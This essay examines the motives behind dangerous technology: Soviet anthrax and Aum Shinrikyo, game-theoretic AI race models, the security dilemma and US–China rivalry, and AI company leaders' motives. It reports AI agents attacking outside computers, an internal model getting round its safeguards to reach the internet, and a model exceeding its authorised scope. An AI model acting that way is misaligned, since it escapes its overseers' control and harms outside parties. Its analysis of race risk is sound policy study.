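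In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. According to Alibek's second-hand account, workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter, and the next shift started the equipment without knowing it was missing. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took away medical records. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues investigated, and in 1994 they reported that at least 66 people had died. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, which fits a leak and not bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, had already admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

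People would not have died that week if someone had replaced the missing filter, or if the state had kept its promise and not run the illegal programme. The leak did not stop the programme, which continued to grow in the 1980s. Because officials hid the cause, no one outside could demand safer laboratories or an end to the work.

A laboratory can leak without any such ambition behind it. Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox in Birmingham, England, in 1978, almost certainly after catching it from a research laboratory in the building where she worked, which was not making weapons. The Soviet programme differed in the amount of dangerous material it handled, its secrecy and its purpose, all of which resulted from state decisions.

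### Aum Shinrikyo's failures

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had more money and more trained scientists than almost any other terrorist group in history. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, ran for parliament with 24 of his followers in 1990, and all of them lost badly. The cult, which had already killed opponents, then turned to weapons of mass destruction. Asahara predicted an apocalyptic war that his followers would survive, and he gave the cult its own ministries, as if preparing to govern. It is hard to say how much he wanted to rule and how much he believed his prophecies.

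The Aum cult first tried biological weapons, making several attempts to spread them in and around Tokyo between 1990 and 1993, with no known deaths. Scientists later found that the anthrax it had sprayed from a Tokyo rooftop was a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals. In June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, aiming at judges in a land dispute, and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five Tokyo underground trains, apparently to disrupt an expected police raid. Because they were rushed, the sarin was of poor quality and they spread it crudely. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, but it could have killed far more.

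Richard Danzig and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study of the cult. They found that Asahara's absolute authority helped Aum start and fund its weapons programmes but then damaged them. He gave important jobs to people he trusted, who were often not the best qualified, and it was difficult to tell him that something had failed.

Aum's technical errors saved lives, although this debate usually treats technical error as a cause of harm. Anything that makes dangerous technology more reliable and easier to use also helps people like Asahara. Aum failed partly because of its own structure and bad luck, so the next such group could succeed.

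### Which cause acts at which stage

Fear, ambition and curiosity drove the decisions to build these weapons, though even the participants disputed how much each mattered. Technical error hardly affected those decisions, apart from a mistaken estimate of Germany's progress. Once the weapons existed, error became the main way they could cause unintended harm. Goldsboro, the false alarms and Sverdlovsk all happened at this later stage.

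Motives also affect the size of the disaster. A false alarm is dangerous only if missiles are ready to fire within minutes, and the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands ready. They did so partly for defence, because each feared losing its missiles to a surprise attack. But by the mid-1980s the two had built more than 60,000 warheads, far more than they needed to retaliate. Rivalry between armed services, contractors' interests and the wish not to look weaker than the other side help to explain the excess.

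Nuclear weapons have so far killed far more people through deliberate use than through accidents. The bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki worked as intended and killed at least 100,000 people, while accidents with nuclear weapons have killed very few. The risk from error comes almost entirely from the possibility of an accidental nuclear war, which has not happened. A launch on a false alarm could kill more people in a day than both bombs did.

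## How does rivalry lead to technical error?

Rivalry made false alarms more dangerous during the Cold War. It can also make errors more frequent if developers skip precautions to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to work out when this happens in a race to build the first powerful AI.

### A race in which safety costs speed

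In the model, several teams compete, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

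In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, no team wants a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's successful AI at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds another team winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The range of team capabilities, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping every precaution adds at most 1 point to a team's score. That rarely changes the winner if capabilities run from 0 to 10, but usually does if they run from 0 to 0.1.

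The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers at the time, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of a rival is worth the difference, se. The team therefore gains ε × se/µ.
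- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The team therefore loses ε/n.

The teams are in equilibrium, meaning that none can do better by changing only its own choice, when the gain equals the loss. Then se/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ ÷ (n × e).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

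With µ = 1, two teams with enmity 1 choose a safety level of 1 ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If their enmity falls to 0.5, they choose a safety level of 1 and the chance of disaster is zero. With five teams and enmity still 0.5, safety is 1 ÷ (5 × 0.5) = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

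Both teams in the 50% case would be better off if they could trust each other. Each has a 25% chance of winning with an AI that works, and would have a 50% chance if both took every precaution. But if one team took every precaution, the other could cut its safety to 0.9. This would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 59.5%, and its chance of winning with an AI that works from 50% to about 54%. Neither team can therefore rely on the other to take every precaution.

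### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that giving teams more information increases the danger. When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a weak team knows that it will probably lose unless it takes risks, so it takes few precautions, while a strong team can be more careful. The danger is greatest when every team is weak, because the winner will then have taken few precautions.

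If every team knows the others' capabilities, the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams. Suppose the leader has a lead of Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team will accept defeat only if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader risks being overtaken if it chooses a safety level above Δ/e. With enmity 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

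The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when rivals know no one's capability, including their own. Whether knowing only their own capability is more dangerous than knowing everyone's depends on the enmity between them and the range of capabilities.

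This model assumes that the highest score always wins, but real research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a measure of how "decisive" a race is, meaning how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. If decisiveness is zero, the winner is random and no state gains by cutting corners. As decisiveness rises without limit, the race approaches the earlier model. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

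They also found that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners to win when they discover they are close. Public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was high. In one of their examples, with µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, this happened above a decisiveness of 6, at which a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. This is hard to apply to AI because nobody has measured how decisive a real technology race is.

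They also considered races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. In the two-team case with enmity 1, if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's and luck plays no part, the chance of disaster under their formula rises from 50% to 75%. Each team's caution still slows it as much as before, but does only half as much to make its own victory safe.

### How motive sets the amount of error

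Every disaster in these models is a technical error, because nobody intends it, but enmity affects how often the errors happen. When two teams know nothing about capabilities and µ is 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from zero to 50%. When µ is 2 or more, the same teams choose complete safety even at enmity 1, because cutting corners gains them too little. Enmity therefore leads to error only where precautions slow a team down. The two causes interact, so removing either the enmity or the slowdown would remove the risk.

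Models like this leave out any error that rivalry does not cause. They assume that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough, and that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Perrow would have disputed the first assumption for complex systems, and NASA managers badly underestimated the risk to the shuttle, which is evidence against the second. The zero risk for two mildly hostile teams follows from these assumptions, so it is not evidence that a friendly race would be safe.

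Making a technology safer can encourage people to take more risk with it, which economists call risk compensation. Suppose a state can deploy a modest system with a 1% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 40% chance, and it would accept a 20% chance for the powerful system but not 40%. If researchers halve the powerful system's risk, the state switches to it, and the chance of disaster rises from 1% to 20%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found the same effect in a model where two states learn about a technology over time. When the states are not using the riskiest versions, making those versions safer helps less than expected and can increase the danger. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post about an online tool for exploring such models, this can happen without competition, but competition often makes it worse.

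Stafford and his co-authors also found that a laggard cuts corners when it is highly hostile to the leader and not far behind. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. A less hostile or less capable laggard waits, and uses the risky technology only if it catches up. So helping a rival catch up may reduce the danger in one race and increase it in another.

### The security dilemma

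In the model, enmity is the difference between how much a team values its own success and how much it values a rival's. A team can have high enmity without desiring power. An ambitious team has a large gap because it wants to win, but a team that wants to be left alone can have an equally large gap because it fears what the rival would do with a victory. The two teams would take the same risks.

The security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950, is the strongest reply to writers who blame ambition. Hobbes had already made much the same point. The dilemma is hard to escape because neither side can be sure that the other's weapons are only for defence. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence.

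AI may do badly on both counts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that, unlike planes or missiles, AI is hard to count, and that measures of its abilities are often wrong. Some analysts cited in the paper think AI will favour attackers, for example by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers that are now hard to hit, though the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to work. A state could also alarm its neighbours even by developing AI for medicine or trade. In the blog post *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler writes that what one side considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to others.

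In the Manhattan Project, fear led people to accept a technical risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but Emery-Xu et al. report that some of them remained worried until the first test in July 1945. Emery-Xu et al. attribute the choice of speed over safety partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. But Germany had surrendered by the time of the test, so that uncertainty cannot explain why the project went ahead with the test. In 1947 Albert Einstein told Newsweek that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

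Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the missile race of the late 1950s as an example. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. Fear of a lead that did not exist had helped to start the American build-up. But the security dilemma explains the start of the race better than its size, because the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965 and built most of them after learning the truth.

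One way to tell fear from ambition is to see how a state responds to a reliable agreement that leaves neither side ahead. A frightened state should accept it, since it would no longer need to fear its rival, while a state that wants to dominate should refuse or cheat. The test is hard to apply because a frightened state may also refuse an agreement it cannot check.

### People in a laboratory race

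There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

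Fernández Domingos and Han's results did not support their preregistered hypotheses. Participants made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and those more willing to gamble on a separate test did not choose unsafe development more often. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in one of the full analyses. When both players had just chosen safe development, those further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was only just statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another, so the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

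These results favour the structural view, because the rival's behaviour predicted unsafe choices and the participants' own taste for risk did not. But nobody measured how much the participants wanted power or status, and the setback harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas the disaster in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe harms everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han found the patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so other researchers need to confirm the patterns with new participants.

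### The case for racing to AGI

The same reasoning now applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as capable people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. People who favour a race think that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else, that a nation's safety depends on who gets that control, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Many also think researchers need more capable systems, both to study and to use as assistants, to learn how to prevent misalignment.

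Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a lead over China so that it could use part of it to work on safety. The race model partly supports this argument. When everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, and complete precautions once the lead is at least as large as the enmity. But a rival can remove the lead by stealing the leader's system or speeding up in response, and the model leaves out theft, sabotage and war.

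Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a lead would last. They wrote in 2025 that the leading AI companies could not stop a determined state from stealing their systems, and that a state about to lose everything might attack a rival's data centres. Racing would also leave less time for safety research. If it doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of systems before a more dangerous one replaced it. Tests that find a system unsafe also do little good if competition keeps its developer from stopping. And preventing misalignment would not prevent the other catastrophes they list, such as a preventive war or a small group using obedient AI to seize control.

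They show how these objections change the choice facing two rival states with a table of payoffs, in which higher numbers are better:

| | As supporters of racing see it | After adding the risks | After also doubting that the winner could dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one races | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 3, other 0 |

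The left-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, yet if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. In the right-hand column, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, racing is no longer the best choice in every case, but it is never the worse one. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

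So their argument depends on a further claim, that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If the rival is certain to race when we do, racing gives us 1 with the right-hand payoffs, while holding back gives us 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it races anyway. Holding back is then better if the chance of the rival racing anyway is below two-thirds, or below one-third with the left-hand payoffs. These fractions only illustrate what the two sides disagree about, because the payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting weight on the exact numbers. A state that is certain its rival will race regardless should race on either set of payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they think no state can be certain of it.

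Rendall and his co-authors describe three risks: the rival wins, the race causes a war, or humans lose control of the AI. They quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought falling behind a rival was worse, much as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that nuclear war was better than communist rule. In the race model, this attitude is an enmity of 1 or more, and it can come entirely from fear.

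Some people hope that China and the United States will work together on safety research, even if they agree on nothing else, so that whoever finishes first knows how to align its AI. But shared safety methods could persuade both sides to deploy systems that they would otherwise have thought too dangerous, an effect known as risk compensation. *The IAEA Solution* suggests a different deal, in which the leader shares some of its other discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The paper's model shows that such a pact can sometimes work without an outside enforcer.

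### Is there a race with China?

American politicians often speak as if the United States and China are in an AI race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins in AI wins. Rendall and colleagues think it far from clear that the two countries are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In public, China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to build it first. The American government has at times loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two were racing. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cited the small amount of government money going into the most advanced systems, the movement of researchers between countries and the free release of many leading models as reasons for doubt.

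Two of the three people who wrote the 2026 paper also wrote the 2025 one, so the papers are not independent. Both rely on the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The evidence is mostly public, which is a weakness because a superintelligence programme could be secret, as the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme were. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The US and China compete over AI, but the public evidence does not show that China's government has made superintelligence its goal.

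The belief in a race can still cause one. If the United States races because it thinks China is racing, China has a reason to start, as in any security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for this view comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with past cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats because they gained from the response. Some of those who spread this view probably believe it. But if others spread it to escape regulation or win contracts, the fear driving the race comes partly from self-interest, and even officials with no wish to dominate anyone may act on it.

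## Why do companies build AI that their own leaders call dangerous?

In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies continued to build more powerful systems.

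The leaders may want to control the technology, or fear that someone worse will build it first. They may also want the money, enjoy the science or expect benefits that outweigh the danger. The many private emails and notes that lawsuits have made public are better evidence of their motives than impressions of their characters. So are the decisions several companies had to make in 2026 about whether to slow down when they stood to lose something by it.

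### Who would control AGI?

OpenAI began with the fear that someone else would build advanced AI first. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A few months earlier Altman had said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In June he proposed a laboratory whose technology would belong to a foundation, with five people in charge, including Musk and himself.

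Joseph Rotblat had joined the atomic bomb project out of a similar fear. Altman's fear had a firmer basis, since Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and really was ahead. But his email did not explain why Google would be worse than anyone else. Musk gave a reason in 2016, writing that a victory for DeepMind would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

OpenAI says its researchers realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. That July, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, estimated that the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. Donations were unlikely to cover that, so the founders discussed adding a company that could take investors' money. They also had to settle who would run it. The Decoder reports that, according to OpenAI, Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the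 post of chief executive.

On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their warning to Musk that the plan could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They and Musk both feared that Hassabis would create one, so they argued that it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

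They didn't trust Altman much more. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, they told him they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. They asked how AGI connected to his political goals, and "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said his stated reasons had changed.

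Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to it, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. He left the board in February 2018, and Altman became chief executive the following year.

The emails are better evidence than interviews because the founders were not writing for the public. They show that the founders thought one person might end up controlling AGI, and that each suspected the others of wanting to be that person. They are weaker evidence of who actually wanted that control. Sutskever and Brockman were also bargaining over their own positions, and anyone who wants to prevent a dictatorship needs enough power to stop one, which is the insecurity Hobbes described.

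### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI tried to solve the problem of control by putting a nonprofit board above its new for-profit arm. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed Altman, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered him and his colleagues jobs, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

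The OpenAI directors' reasons for dismissing Altman came out slowly. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and publicly regretted it within days. He testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust and found no sign that worries about product safety or the pace of development had caused it. The firm also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

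The record only partly supports the common account of this as a fight between safety and greed. Most of the accusations concern Altman's honesty with the people supervising him. Someone who wanted control might mislead a board, but so might an impatient manager who thought the board slow or foolish. The employees' motives are just as hard to separate. They may have been loyal to Altman, or have thought that the company and its mission would collapse without him. They were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

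The episode is much better evidence about structure than about anyone's character. The board could legally remove its chief executive, but it could not make the decision last, because the staff could leave with him and the largest investor was ready to hire them.

### What the Musk trial settled

Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In 2024 he sued OpenAI. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he had given it $38 million in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of shifting it toward making money behind his back. PBS reported that OpenAI's other founders replied that he had known of the plans all along.

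The case produced some of the most direct evidence of a financial motive. Musk's lawyers obtained private notes from 2017 in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI said Musk's side quoted the notes out of context. The notes show that Brockman thought about becoming very rich while he was arguing about who should control AGI, but not that he would have given up the project without the money.

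After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours on 18 May 2026 and unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed those claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict form told jurors to stop once they had found the claims late, according to *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary published by Mondaq. When the commentary was published, Musk had vowed to appeal but had not yet done so. His competition law claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still before the court, and a mediator was trying to settle the whole case.

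Neither the trial nor its verdict proves whether OpenAI kept its promises. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the testimony exposed the "fears and ambitions" of both men, and the documents contain many examples of both.

### Five explanations

Altman has blamed the wish for control. In April 2026, shortly before the trial and just after someone reportedly threw an incendiary device at his house, he wrote on his blog about the conflicts between AI companies. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him as writing that AGI "makes people do crazy things". The ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* gives its owner great power and corrupts him. Altman explained that the ring was the idea of being the one who controls AGI, not AGI itself, and he recommended sharing the technology widely so that nobody would have the ring.

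Altman's admission that the desire for power shapes his industry deserves some weight because he is an insider. It also suited him, since he was about to face Musk in court and his company makes money by selling the technology widely. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* noted that he was asking the public to lower the temperature on AI, and questioned who had raised it.

The journalist Karen Hao makes a broader case in *Empire of AI* (2025), based on interviews with about 260 people, including more than 90 current or former OpenAI employees. She argues that AI companies, like colonial empires, take other people's data and creative work, rely on poorly paid workers such as the Kenyans who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI, and justify this with a mission they must complete before an evil rival does. In her account, the mission lets a few people gather money and power without answering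 to anyone. But she reports that Sutskever talked of building a bunker for OpenAI's scientists before the release of AGI, which sounds like real fear. Her comparison therefore fits the companies' actions better than their leaders' feelings, since empires had sincere missionaries too.

The second explanation, fear that someone worse will get there first, has the most support in the companies' own documents. Its weakness is that the feared rival keeps changing. OpenAI's founders feared Google, and then one another. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed about safety. Musk presented xAI as a counterweight to the existing companies. Each founder may have been sincere, but together they added more teams to the race, which makes it more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues.

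Amodei now mostly worries about authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company that declines to build AI deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. But he also called AI companies "the next tier of risk" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), because they control huge data centres and could brainwash their users. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported the next month, he said he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power was gathering around a few companies "almost overnight, almost by accident".

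This is better evidence than a boast, because it invites regulators to look at Anthropic. But Quartz read the January essay partly as a positioning statement, and a chief executive who warns about dangerous AI companies may hope that customers and governments will see his as the safe one.

Money is the simplest explanation, and it does not require anyone to want power. In January Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake as a trap that makes restraint difficult. Money explains the companies' behaviour better than that of some of their leaders. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI, though he has investments in other companies that may gain from its success. Money would also not explain why Musk, already one of the richest people in the world, gave millions to OpenAI when it was a charity. But once a company has taken investors' money, its leaders must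 earn it back, whatever they personally care about.

Scientific curiosity is harder to find in company records, but scientists have admitted that it motivates them. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the New Yorker in 2015 that he could give the usual arguments for his work, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Oppenheimer had said much the same about the hydrogen bomb. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Researchers still need someone to pay for the machines, so curiosity is unlikely to determine how fast a company develops AI.

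Amodei mostly cites AI's benefits as his reason. He trained as a biologist, lost his father to a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and survived a cancer that would have killed him fifty years ago. There is no good reason to doubt this motive, but it explains why he would want AI to exist more than why he would want his own company to build it. Someone who cared only about cures would be glad to get them from any competent laboratory.

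Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers this with a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a careful company succeeds and its rivals copy its safety methods to attract the same staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He concedes that the strategy works better for a leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If he is right, someone who cares only about safety has a reason to want to lead, which outsiders could not distinguish from ambition.

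### When caution was costly

Statements like these cost little, so it helps to look at occasions when safety and commercial advantage pulled in different directions.

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped this promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping on its own would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. People who fear that a worse company will take the lead would be expected to make this decision, but a company that cared about revenue would have made it too, as would any team in the race model that minded losing enough.

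At about the same time, according to Amodei, Anthropic was holding back its Mythos model. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, quotes him as writing in October that the delay, from February to June, had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic dropped a written promise while giving up part of its lead to exercise some of the caution it had promised, and its rewritten policy was a poor guide to its conduct.

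OpenAI paused training twice after its AI agents had attacked computers outside the company. In August 2026 it stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. It later said that this pause had hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably kept within its authorised scope in internal tests.

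These were real costs, but carrying on might have cost more. A company whose software has broken into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, so leaders who cared only about profit would probably have paused too. The pauses are evidence that OpenAI took the incidents seriously, but much weaker evidence of why it did.

In July, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", about slowing down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the state of the AI race by August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, though the companies had no formal agreement. The staff's letter is somewhat better evidence of fear than a chief executive's essay, because many employees own shares and would lose money if their company fell behind,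 and slowing down gives them no extra control. But employees who doubt that a letter will change much risk little by signing it.

Amodei used the same phrase for his essay of 12 September. He proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that democratic countries and their companies coordinate the pace of development, and that they then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Infobae (2026) pointed out in *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* that Anthropic had committed to only one step on its own, letting outsiders observe its work, while slowing down still depended on rivals and governments. Antitrust law may also forbid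 competitors from agreeing to slow down, so Amodei asked for an exemption.

On 30 November Amodei went further, announcing that Anthropic had delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities for 14 days after its training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security work and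 was moving more than 100 others.

This is the best case so far of a company slowing down without a public scandal to push it, but it has weaknesses. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Smaller research continued, and new products came out in September and November as usual. Anthropic had also already told investors about the delay in October, in the filing for its public share sale. Tech Trenches admits that the filing supports Anthropic's account, since a company that lies in such a document risks legal penalties.

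Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, 11 days before the essay, so a reputation for care was very valuable to the company at the time. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the essay, according to the Chinese version of the same article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. It is unclear how much of the rise the essay caused, because the shares joined a major index the same day. UA.News also reports that the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti thinks slowing down suits the laboratories financially, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. Investors can see a path to profit more easily if the companies stop spending billions on an endless race.

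### What conduct can show about motives

It is hard to judge leaders' motives by their conduct because different motives often lead to the same decision. The table lists what each motive would probably lead a company's leader to do.

| Main motive | Build AGI? | Accept a costly delay? | Let a capable rival with the same aims finish first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish for control | Yes | If the AI itself might escape control, or rivals must also wait | No |
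| Fear of someone worse | Yes | If the lead is large enough or rivals also wait | Yes, if the rival seems trustworthy |
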